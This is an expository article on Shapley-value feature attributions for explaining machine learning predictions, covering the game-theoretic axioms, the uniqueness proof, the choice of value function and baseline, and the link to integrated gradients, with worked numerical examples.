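# Shapley values for explaining model predictions, and why different definitions disagree

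## How a prediction is divided among features

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group produces among its members. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the study of what players can gain by acting together. Machine learning researchers use the same rule to explain predictions, treating a model's input variables, called features, as the players and the prediction as the thing to divide. Each feature receives a number, called its attribution, and the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and some starting value.

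Shapley values are a very popular way to explain predictions, and Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, counted 24 distinct algorithms for computing them. Some differ only in speed, but others compute different quantities, so a feature can receive two different attributions for the same model's prediction, sometimes with opposite signs. These algorithms all use Shapley's formula, but their results can disagree because they first turn the model into a game in different ways.

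### The attribution problem

A model here is a function f that takes n feature values, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one number, such as a price or a probability. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) call the task of dividing that number among the features of one input the "attribution problem". In their example, a model makes loan decisions, and the attributions show an applicant how much each feature influenced the decision on her loan. Many papers call the input being explained the explicand.

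*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives an early example. Its model predicted a 67% chance of survival for one Titanic passenger, compared with 32% for passengers in general. She was an adult woman travelling third class. Of these three features, only her sex raised her predicted chance. Travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

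In a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, each feature adds its own term βᵢxᵢ whatever values the other features have, so βᵢxᵢ is a natural attribution. Chen and colleagues point out that even this attribution depends on an implicit comparison. It measures the effect of having the value xᵢ instead of zero, and zero is a strange alternative for a feature like a person's height.

Tree ensembles and neural networks are not sums of one term per feature, so what one feature adds depends on the others. Changing one feature at a time and checking whether the output moves can therefore be very misleading. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the expression 1 OR 1, which equals 1. If either value is hidden, the other still guarantees a result of 1, so this test would imply that neither value had anything to do with the result.

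Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, describe the opposite case, a classifier that returns "yes" only for people who are both old and on a high income. For someone young and on a low income, changing either feature alone leaves the answer at "no". They also tested a classifier trained on a standard dataset of personal attributes and incomes. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single feature had any influence when randomised on its own. Both papers conclude that sets of features must be considered, and both use game theory to derive each feature's influence from the influence of the sets.

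### Games and the Shapley value

A game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of N, called a coalition. This number is what the members of S obtain when only they take part. By convention, the empty coalition obtains nothing, so v(∅) = 0. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit on a given day is v(S) when only the employees in S work. The question is how much to pay each employee for her part in the full profit, v(N).

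The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not include her is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in v when she joins. This number can vary greatly with S. For example, a salesman adds little to a coalition that has nobody to make the goods.

Shapley's solution is to average over the possibilities. Datta and colleagues describe the procedure as players entering a room one by one in a random order, with each player receiving whatever she adds to the group already inside. Her Shapley value is her expected payment. There are n! possible orders, so

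φᵢ(v) = (1 / n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)],

where Pᵢ is the set of players who come before i in the order. This is the joining-order form.

Many orders put the same people ahead of player i, and grouping those orders saves work. If S is the set ahead of her, its members can line up in |S|! ways, and the players behind her can line up in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Multiplying the two gives the number of orders in which exactly S precedes i. Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, use this count to pass from the joining-order form to the subset formula, which is the one most papers print:

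φᵢ(v) = the sum, over all S ⊆ N∖{i}, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The factorials give every coalition size the same total weight and divide that weight equally among coalitions of the same size. With three players, the weights for player 1 are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one other player, and 1/3 for the coalition of both others. Player i's value is therefore their expected marginal contribution when a size from 0 to n − 1 is drawn uniformly at random, followed by a coalition of that size from the other players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value similarly, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

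In a game with two players, A and B, A earns v(A) = 10 alone, B earns v(B) = 20 alone, and together they earn v(AB) = 50. The players can join in two orders, A first or B first.

| Order | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| A enters first | 10 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| B enters first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The Shapley values are 20 for A and 30 for B, and they add up to the 50 that the pair earns.

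We can also get the same numbers by splitting the gain from cooperation equally. A earns 10 alone and B earns 20, so 20 of the 50 they earn together exists only because they cooperate. Giving each player half of that 20 leaves A with 10 + 10 = 20 and B with 20 + 10 = 30. Štrumbelj and Kononenko build their method this way. They break v into one piece for each coalition, the part that its members produce jointly and no smaller group produces. They share each piece equally among the members because it would vanish if any member were missing, and they prove that the resulting totals are the Shapley values.

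We could also divide the surplus of 50 in proportion to what each player earns alone, on the grounds that B is stronger and should get more. A would then get about 16.7 and B about 33.3. The case for equal shares rests on a set of axioms, or conditions that a fair division should meet, and only the Shapley value satisfies all of them.

The calculation grows quickly because a game with n players has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is about a million for 20 features and more than a billion for 30. Programs therefore usually either average over a sample of orders or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

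### Why a model is not yet a game

None of this applies directly to machine learning models, because they "are not coalitional games by default", as Chen and colleagues put it. A value function accepts any set of players, but a model needs a complete list of feature values. We can evaluate f for an applicant with an income, an age and a postcode, but f has no output for an income alone. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values.

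It is uncontroversial that a present feature keeps the value it has in the input being explained, so when every feature is present, the value is just the prediction, v(N) = f(x). The difficulty is in defining v(S) when some of the inputs to f are missing. Their values can be borrowed from a reference input, averaged over data, or derived from a causal model of how the features arise. This choice determines v and therefore the attributions.

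Štrumbelj and Kononenko average the model's output over all possible values of the absent features, treating every combination as equally likely. In the OR example, three of the four combinations of 0 and 1 give 1, so the average is 3/4 when both values are hidden. Once either value is known to be 1, the output is always 1. The first feature revealed therefore adds 1/4, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/8, whereas the one-at-a-time test wrongly gave both zero.

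But the starting value of 3/4 came from treating all four combinations as equally likely. If zeros replaced the absent values instead, the starting value would be 0 OR 0 = 0, the first feature to join would add 1, and each feature would receive 1/2. The attributions would be four times as large for the same function and input.

A model usually has an output even when every feature is absent (3/4 or 0 in this example), so v(∅) does not always equal 0, the value set by convention. Subtracting v(∅) from every v(S) satisfies the convention without changing any marginal contribution. The attributions therefore add up to v(N) − v(∅), the prediction minus the starting value. Lundberg and Lee keep the starting value as a separate term, φ₀, so that f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ.

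Some differences between definitions don't change the attributions. Datta and colleagues start with all features in place and define v(S) as the change in the output when the features in S receive random replacement values. This is the room-entering procedure in reverse, with players leaving one at a time. In the game of A and B, the pair loses 30 if A leaves first and 40 if B leaves first, and loses the rest of the 50 when the second player leaves. A's average is (30 + 10)/2 = 20 and B's is (40 + 20)/2 = 30, the same as when the players enter. Definitions that use the same rule for replacing absent features give the same attributions, whether they start with all the features or none.

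Researchers have applied the Shapley formula to a series of different games. Shapley published the value in 1953, and *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) records that it became a central concept in cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics. In statistics, *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) traces the idea to Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. In 1980 they proposed ranking the variables in a linear regression by the variance each one explains when it enters the model, averaged over all orders of entry. Stufken noticed in 1992 that a generalised version of this proposal was equivalent to the Shapley value, and Lipovetsky and Conklin reinvented the method using game theory in 2001. These statistical methods divided a model's fit to a whole dataset. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to single predictions,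 first in a 2009 version that retrained the classifier on every subset of features, then in a 2010 version that used one trained classifier and replacement values. In 2016, Datta and colleagues published a framework for auditing automated decisions, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended Štrumbelj's method to cover other techniques. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee brought six existing methods under one framework, SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations). Their software package of the same name is now the best-known tool for dividing predictions this way.

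### A loan model with two features

A very small loan model is enough to expose the choice about absent features. Feature 1 is high income and feature 2 is home ownership, and each is either 0 (no) or 1 (yes). The population of applicants looks like this:

| | No home (x₂ = 0) | Owns a home (x₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Low income (x₁ = 0)** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **High income (x₁ = 1)** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Half of the applicants have a high income, and half own a home. The two features tend to go together. Applicants with both make up 40% of the total, so 80% of home owners have a high income, compared with 20% of applicants who don't own a home.

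The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ returns 1 (approval) for every applicant with a high income and 0 (refusal) for everyone else. Home ownership, x₂, is an unused feature because changing it never changes the output. The applicant has a high income and owns a home, so her input is (1, 1) and the prediction is 1.

Two features give four coalitions, and two of their values are easy to compute. When both features are present, v({1, 2}) = f(1, 1) = 1. When only income is present, v({1}) = 1 as well, because f gives the same output whatever value stands in for home ownership.

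That leaves v(∅) and v({2}). For v({2}), the applicant's home ownership is present but her income, the only feature f depends on, is absent. If we consider only the formula for f, v({2}) should equal v(∅), because home ownership does not affect the output. But given the table, a home owner probably has a high income, which is a reason to set v({2}) higher. The model alone does not determine which choice is right.

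## The axioms and what the uniqueness theorem proves

Shapley proved that exactly one rule for dividing a total, now called the Shapley value, satisfies four axioms: efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Each axiom is a condition on a rule φ, which takes any game v and returns a number φᵢ(v) for every player i. The axioms involve only v, not the model f behind it, which limits what the theorem can prove about explanations.

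### The four axioms

Efficiency requires the values to add up to what the whole group obtains: φ₁(v) + … + φₙ(v) = v(N), with v(∅) = 0. Sundararajan and Najmi treat this as part of the attribution problem itself, which is to divide the entire difference between a prediction and its starting value among the features. However, some sensible measures of influence don't add up to that difference. Datta and colleagues' classifier outputs 1 for people who are both old and on a high income and 0 for everyone else, and absent features are replaced with zeros. For someone who is both, changing either feature alone takes the output from 1 to 0, so measured this way each feature accounts for the whole difference. Efficiency requires the two values to add up to 1, and each feature gets 1/2, although no change to a single feature moves the output by 1/2.

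Symmetry requires equal values for interchangeable players. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v). Sundararajan and Najmi call this "a natural requirement with obvious justification", and it's hard to object to when the values are payments to players. When they explain a prediction, though, we may know something about the features that isn't captured in v. In *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, Aaron Fisher gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses arm fractures from a physical exam and an X-ray. The exam almost always comes first, when it can change the doctor's estimate a lot. After an X-ray it might change nothing, so averaging the two orders equally can understate what exams contribute in practice. In an ordinary game we could subtract the cost of recruiting each player from v, but here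 v is measured in probability, so we can't subtract the price of an X-ray from it.

Under the dummy axiom, a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. Formally, if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0. It is less clear when a feature should count as adding nothing. An auditor who suspects that a lender's model uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity might want ethnicity to receive some credit, even though the model doesn't use ethnicity directly.

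Linearity requires φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w) for any games v and w and any numbers a and b. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that an attribution forces a function into a linear form, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the function already has. For example, a random forest averages its trees' outputs, so we would expect its attributions to be the average of the trees' attributions.

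Linearity is the least intuitive of the four axioms, and it rules out proportional division. In the game of A and B, dividing the 50 in proportion to their solo earnings of 10 and 20 gave A about 16.7. That division is efficient, treats interchangeable players equally and gives a dummy nothing. But the game is the sum of two simpler games. In the first, A always adds 10 and B always adds 20. In the second, the pair makes 20 together and nothing alone. Proportional division gives A 10 in the first game, and symmetry and efficiency give her 10 in the second, so linearity requires that she get 20 in total, not 16.7. Someone who thinks stronger players deserve more of a joint gain has to reject linearity, and the theorem provides no argument against doing so.

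### Proving that only one rule is left

The proof breaks a game into simple pieces, settles each piece with efficiency, symmetry and dummy, and adds the answers with linearity.

The pieces are called unanimity games. For a non-empty coalition T, the unanimity game u_T assigns 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other coalition, like a logical AND of the members of T.

Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, v = the sum of c_T × u_T over all non-empty coalitions T. To find the weights, start with single players, where c_T is just what the player earns alone. For a pair, c_T is what the pair earns minus what its members earn alone. In general,

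c_T = v(T) − the sum of c_R over all smaller non-empty coalitions R inside T.

The weights of the coalitions inside S then add up to v(S), as they should. There is no freedom at any point, so each game has only one set of weights. We can also compute them directly with the inclusion-exclusion principle, which Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, use to break models into similar pieces:

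c_T = the sum, over all S ⊆ T, of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S).

Now take a single piece, c_T × u_T. Players outside T never change its value, so the dummy axiom gives them 0. Any two members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts. By efficiency those amounts add up to c_T, and each member must receive c_T / |T|. Linearity then lets us add the pieces back together:

φᵢ(v) = the sum, over all T that contain i, of c_T / |T|.

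Any rule that satisfies the axioms must return this number, so there is at most one such rule. Averaging each player's marginal contribution over all joining orders satisfies them. In each order the marginal contributions add up to v(N), because each is the change in value from the coalition just before that player joins. Interchangeable players get the same average, since every order can be paired with the one in which the two swap places. A dummy adds 0 in every order, so its average is 0. When two games are added, each player's marginal contributions add too, and so do the averages. The formula above is therefore the Shapley value in another form.

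Gevaert and Saeys give a three-player game that is easy to break up by hand.

| Coalition T | v(T) | Weight c_T | Share per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {3} | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 5 | 5 − 1 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 7 | 7 − 2 − 4 = 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 8 | 8 − 1 − 2 − 4 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which add up to the 8 that the players earned together. Gevaert and Saeys compare them with a simpler rule that gives each player the average worth of the coalitions she belongs to. That rule gives 4.25, 5 and 6, for a total of 15.25, nearly twice what the players earned.

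According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley originally proved his theorem only for superadditive games, in which two separate groups are always worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. Models often produce games that aren't superadditive. In the example of 1 OR 1 with averaged replacements, each feature alone raises the output by 1/4, but both together also raise it by 1/4. The proof above doesn't need superadditivity, so it covers these games too.

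The uniqueness theorem still applies when a user has only one prediction to explain and cares about only one game. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a game v even if we impose them only on the games we can build by adding and subtracting v's subgames, where a subgame keeps only some of the players.

### Every interaction is split equally

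The formula c_T / |T| gives each member of T an equal share of what the members produce jointly, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³ for the input (5, 1), with zeros in place of absent features. The output is 216. Feature 1 alone produces 125 and feature 2 alone produces 1, so the remaining 90 comes from their interaction. Each feature gets half of that 90, even though one value is five times the other, which makes the attributions 170 and 46. Under the axioms, neither the size of a feature's value nor the size of its solo effect can influence its share of the interaction.

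Splitting interactions equally can also hide an effect. The XOR function returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For the input (1, 1), again with zeros for absent features, each feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1, but both together give 0, so the interaction is −2. Each feature's attribution is its solo effect plus half the interaction, which is 1 − 1 = 0, even though changing either feature would flip the output.

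### Dropping an axiom

No axiom follows from the other three, because for each one there is a rule that breaks only that axiom. Proportional division, with the Shapley value used when the solo earnings add up to zero, breaks only linearity. Giving every player v(N)/n breaks only the dummy axiom, and would credit every feature equally whatever the model did. Researchers have explained models with rules that break only efficiency and with rules that break only symmetry.

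The best-known rule without efficiency is the Banzhaf value, which gives all coalitions of the other players the same weight:

βᵢ(v) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × the sum, over all S ⊆ N∖{i}, of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

In a unanimity game, the Banzhaf value gives each member of T a share of 1/2^(|T| − 1), which equals the Shapley share only when T has one or two players. For f = x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with zeros for absent features, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so a quarter of the output is left unattributed. The two values differ only when at least three features interact. Gevaert and Saeys include a Banzhaf method for tree models among the explanation methods they classify. Without efficiency, the other three axioms don't single out the Banzhaf value either, because doubling every Shapley value would also satisfy them.

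Symmetry contributes only the requirement that we weight all joining orders equally, so without it we can use other weights. Fisher illustrates this with an invented screening case for COVID-19. An analyst puts a health worker's probability of infection at 0.10 before seeing any evidence, and at 0.98 after learning that she has no cough, has a fever and has tested positive on a nasal swab. Fever adds 0.10 if the analyst learns about it first, but only 0.03 right after the swab result, because the probability is already close to 1. If we weight all six orders equally, fever receives about 0.07 and the swab about 0.84. If we use only the two orders that end with the swab, which is closer to how clinics work, fever receives 0.10 and the swab 0.83. Both sets of attributions, including the negative one for having no cough, add up to 0.88, and both give a dummy nothing.

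### Young's theorem

In 1985 the economist Peyton Young proved uniqueness without assuming linearity or dummy. He replaced them with strong monotonicity, which requires that if player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game v as in game w, then φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w) (as stated in van Batenburg, 2025, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*). Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

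Strong monotonicity implies that a player's value depends only on her own marginal contributions. If these are the same in two games, the condition applies in both directions, so her value must be the same in both. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this implies the dummy axiom. A dummy has the same marginal contributions as she would in a game where every coalition earns 0. Efficiency and symmetry give every player 0 in that game, so the dummy's value must be 0 in the original game too.

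The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of unanimity pieces with non-zero weight. If there are none, everyone gets 0. Now suppose the rule equals the Shapley value for all games with fewer pieces than v. If a player is missing from at least one piece, we can delete that piece without changing any of her marginal contributions, so her value in v equals her value in the smaller game, which is her Shapley value. The remaining players belong to every piece, so they are interchangeable. Symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency fixes the total of those shares.

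For someone who doubts linearity, this is a better argument for the Shapley value. Strong monotonicity also has a natural meaning for retrained models. If a feature contributes more in every context after retraining, its attribution shouldn't fall.

### Lundberg and Lee's version

Lundberg and Lee based SHAP on Young's theorem. They describe an input by a string x′ of zeros and ones, where 1 means a feature is present, and assume a mapping hₓ that turns any such string back into an input the model accepts. Changing a one to a zero removes that feature, so hₓ serves as the value function. They then require three properties.

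- Local accuracy: f(x) = φ₀ plus the sum of φᵢ over the present features.
- Missingness: if x′ᵢ = 0, then φᵢ = 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that feature i's marginal contribution stays the same or increases in every coalition, then φᵢ doesn't decrease.

Local accuracy is the efficiency axiom, and consistency is strong monotonicity. Missingness concerns features that the input itself lacks, such as those whose measurement failed, so it requires nothing when the input is complete. This makes it different from the dummy axiom, which it can resemble.

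Lundberg and Lee leave symmetry off the list, stating that it's redundant in this setting, so only the Shapley value satisfies the three properties. They conclude that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

Sundararajan and Najmi show with a counterexample that this is wrong. Their model is f = x₁·x₂·x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature is independently 1 with a very small probability ε and otherwise 0. If we average over absent features, v(S) is 1 when all three are present, ε when one is absent, ε² when two are absent and ε³ when all are absent. The Shapley value gives each feature about 1/3. If we instead add the features in the fixed order x₁, x₂, x₃ and give each one its marginal contribution, the attributions are ε² − ε³, ε − ε² and 1 − ε, or roughly 0, 0 and 1. They add up to the right total, so local accuracy holds. Consistency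 holds because each attribution is a single marginal contribution, which can't fall when all of that feature's marginal contributions stay the same or rise. Missingness holds because no feature is missing.

Two later authors reached the same conclusion. Fisher proves that any weighting of the orders satisfies Lundberg and Lee's conditions, as long as the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis gives a counterexample with two features. Each feature has a value of 1 alone and the pair has a value of 3, but a fixed order gives one feature 2 and the other 1. Both authors find the mistake in the step of the proof that swaps two features and assumes their attributions swap too. This assumes that the names of features can't matter, which Fisher notes is a stronger condition than symmetry.

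van Batenburg then repairs the theorem by adding symmetry and applying both symmetry and consistency only to features that the input actually has. The restriction is necessary. If a missing feature were interchangeable with a present one, missingness would give the missing feature 0, symmetry would give the present one 0 as well, and local accuracy could fail.

There seems to be no published defence of the original claim. Fisher discussed his comment with the SHAP authors while writing it, and thanks Lundberg for his help. Lee (2022) includes symmetry among the axioms in lecture slides on Shapley values. The theorem is sound once symmetry is restored, but symmetry needs its own justification, and Fisher's medical examples show why we might not always want it.

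Sundararajan and Najmi also object to Deep SHAP, a fast method for neural networks in Lundberg and Lee's paper, which applies the Shapley value to one layer at a time. Suppose a network computes x₁·x₂·x₃ by multiplying x₁ and x₂ and then multiplying by x₃. Deep SHAP splits the output equally between x₃ and the product x₁·x₂, then splits the product's half equally between x₁ and x₂, so x₃ gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets the 1/2 instead, although the function is the same. Each layer's division satisfies the axioms for that layer's game, but the combined result violates symmetry for the whole function.

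### From one game to one model

To show that Shapley values are the only fair explanation of a prediction, someone would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. A fair division of a game satisfies the four axioms.
2. Exactly one division of each game v satisfies them.
3. A model f and an input x determine exactly one game v.
4. Therefore a prediction f(x) has exactly one fair division.

The first premise is a judgement that people can reasonably dispute, and Shapley's theorem proves the second. The argument fails at the third, because someone has to choose what replaces the absent features, and no axiom determines that choice. Lundberg and Lee include this condition in their own statement, where they claim a single answer only "for a given simplified input mapping".

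Gevaert and Saeys include nine methods in their classification that apply Shapley's formula to a model's output for a single input, and they list nine different rules for removing features. The uniqueness theorem holds under each rule, so it can't help anyone choose between them. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the wider field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

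Choosing v still leaves a problem, because the axioms describe v while the reader of an explanation usually wants to know about f. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a property of f need not carry over to v. The dummy axiom is the clearest case. In the loan model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, home ownership is unused. Its Shapley value is

φ₂ = ½ × [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v({1, 2}) − v({1})] = ½ × [v({2}) − v(∅)],

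because v({1, 2}) and v({1}) are both 1. Home ownership therefore gets zero only if v({2}) = v(∅).

A present feature can affect v(S) both as an argument of f and by influencing the values we choose for the absent features. If the replacements don't depend on the present features, adding an unused feature to a coalition changes only an argument that f ignores, so the feature is a dummy in v. But if we use the applicant's home ownership to guess her income, its presence changes the incomes we feed to the model, and v({2}) differs from v(∅). Home ownership then receives credit without violating the dummy axiom, because it isn't a dummy in that game. Conversely, the only feature the model uses can be a dummy in v. This happens if the applicant's income is "high" and the value that replaces it is also "high", because removing her income then changes nothing.

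Symmetry has the same problem. Sundararajan and Najmi take f = x + y for two independent features that are each 1 or 2, where x is 2 with probability p and y is 2 with probability q. For the input (2, 2), averaging over absent features gives attributions of 1 − p to x and 1 − q to y. Swapping x and y doesn't change f, and both features equal 2 here, but the one less likely to be 2 gets more credit. That seems reasonable if the question is how this input differs from a typical one, so it isn't obvious that a good explanation must satisfy symmetry for f.

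Linearity carries over more easily. If v(S) is an average of f's outputs, and the weights in that average don't depend on f, then adding two models adds their games. Sundararajan and Najmi report a failure of linearity when absent features are drawn from their distribution conditional on the present ones. However, in their example they count only one feature as a player when explaining each of two functions separately, but count both when explaining the sum. If both features are players throughout, the attributions add up as linearity requires.

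Efficiency holds under every replacement rule, but as the OR example showed, the total being divided can differ from one rule to another.

We could instead state the axioms directly for f and see which methods satisfy them. Sundararajan and Najmi do this, and note that when features are continuous, infinitely many methods satisfy all four axioms in this form. They need further axioms to single out baseline Shapley, which takes the values of absent features from one reference input, and someone still has to choose that input.

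## Replacing absent features with a reference input

The simplest way to fill in absent features is to choose one complete reference input, the baseline, and copy the missing values from it. If x is the input being explained and x′ is the baseline, the value function is

v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere).

Applying the Shapley formula to this game gives baseline Shapley. Since v(∅) = f(x′) and v(N) = f(x), the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

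In the loan example, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₁ indicates high income and x₂ indicates home ownership. The applicant has both, so the input is (1, 1). Two baselines give different games for this input.

| Coalition | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | f(0, 0) = 0 | f(1, 0) = 1 |
| Income | f(1, 0) = 1 | f(1, 0) = 1 |
| Home ownership | f(0, 1) = 0 | f(1, 1) = 1 |
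| Both | f(1, 1) = 1 | f(1, 1) = 1 |
| **Attributions** | **(1, 0)** | **(0, 0)** |

With (0, 0), we are asking why the model approved her when it would refuse someone with a low income and no home. Her income accounts for the whole difference. With (1, 0), we are comparing her with someone who also has a high income but owns no home. The model approves them both, so there is no difference to attribute. Both answers are correct, but the zero attributions from (1, 0) don't prove that the model ignores income. Merrick and Taly (2020) describe attributions this way in *The Explanation Game*, as contrastive explanations of an input relative to reference inputs.

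Home ownership, which the model doesn't use, gets zero with both baselines and would with any other, because the replacement values don't depend on which features are present.

Changing the baseline can also reverse an attribution's sign. In a linear model, baseline Shapley attributes βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) to feature i. If a model adds one point for every $1,000 of income, an applicant who earns $50,000 gets +20 for income against a baseline of $30,000, and −30 against a baseline of $80,000.

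### Choosing the baseline

Many programs use zero as the reference value for every feature. This is convenient, but what zero means depends on how the data was recorded. Zero degrees Celsius is 32 degrees Fahrenheit, so an analyst with Celsius data and an analyst with Fahrenheit data make different comparisons when they both use zero.

In an image, zero usually means black, so an all-zero baseline is a black image. A feature whose value equals its baseline value always gets zero credit, because swapping one for the other changes nothing. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of a model identifying a blackbird, where the black pixels that make up the bird get no credit. The paper mentions a TensorFlow tutorial that deals with this by averaging the results from a black baseline and a white one.

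The mean of the data seems less arbitrary, but it may not describe anyone. In the loan population, the mean is (0.5, 0.5), although every applicant has a value of 0 or 1 for each feature. This causes no problem for f = x₁, because f(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 is also the average prediction. But if the model were f = x₁·x₂, which approves only applicants who have both features, the average prediction would be 0.4, because 40% of applicants have both, while the prediction at the mean would be 0.25. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the mean baseline gives the same attributions as averaging over the data if the model is linear and the features are independent, but otherwise the two can differ.

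We can also choose a baseline to suit the reader of the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation limited to things she can change, such as finishing high school, is more useful to someone refused a loan than one that mentions her age. A baseline that matches her on every feature she can't change gives such an explanation, because those features then get attributions of exactly zero.

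A hypothetical model adds 20 points for a diploma and 30 points for being over 40, and a 25-year-old without a diploma asks why her score is low. Compared with a 45-year-old who has a diploma, she gets −20 for education and −30 for age. Compared with a 25-year-old who has a diploma, she gets −20 for education and 0 for age. The second comparison is more useful to her, but it is a poor choice for an auditor looking for age discrimination because it hides the effect of age, which is the larger of the two.

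For other kinds of data, Sarpong and Commey list baselines such as a blurred image or a paraphrase of a sentence. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a new way to handle baselines for neural networks, notes that different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations. It cites earlier work arguing that each baseline corresponds to a different notion of a missing feature. If no single baseline is clearly best, we can average the attributions over many baselines.

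### Integrated gradients

Baseline Shapley moves each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one jump. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method that moves all the features gradually and at the same time. Their method, integrated gradients, follows the straight line from x′ to x and measures how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. The response to feature i at any point is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, and the attribution is

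IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

This is the feature's total change multiplied by its average derivative on the line. The derivative at x alone can miss a feature's effect. For example, f(x) = min(x, 1) has derivative 0 at x = 2, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Along the line from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. The attribution is therefore 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the change in output. With several features, the attributions still add up to f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

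Integrated gradients takes much less computation than an exact Shapley calculation. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, the original recommendation was to compute the gradient at 20 to 300 points, whereas baseline Shapley requires evaluating 2ⁿ coalitions. However, integrated gradients needs a model with useful derivatives. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the method can't explain it.

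Sundararajan and Najmi explain how to get from one method to the other. They divide each feature's change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, into m equal steps and treat every step as a separate player. A random order of these n·m players is a random walk from x′ to x that moves one feature a little at a time. Each feature's attribution is the sum of the Shapley values of its steps.

If m = 1, each feature makes its whole change at once, which gives baseline Shapley. If m is large, a random order mixes the steps of different features, so at any point each feature has completed roughly the same fraction of its steps and the walk stays close to the straight line. If f is smooth, the attributions approach integrated gradients as m grows.

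We can watch this happen for the earlier example of f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline.

| Steps per feature | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline Shapley) | 170 | 46 |
| 2 | 175 | 41 |
| 10 | 179 | 37 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | 180 | 36 |

With m steps, the attributions are 180 − 10/m and 36 + 10/m, which approach 180 and 36 as m grows. We can check this limit from the formula. Both partial derivatives are 3(x₁ + x₂)². At the point t on the line, the features sum to 6t, so each derivative is 108t², which averages 36 from t = 0 to t = 1. Multiplying this average by the features' changes, 5 and 1, gives 180 and 36.

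### Powers, products and minimums

Expanding the cube shows where the 10 points of difference come from.

| Term | Value at (5, 1) | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁³ | 125 | 125 and 0 | 125 and 0 |
| 3x₁²x₂ | 75 | 37.5 and 37.5 | 50 and 25 |
| 3x₁x₂² | 15 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 5 and 10 |
| x₂³ | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| **Total** | **216** | **170 and 46** | **180 and 36** |

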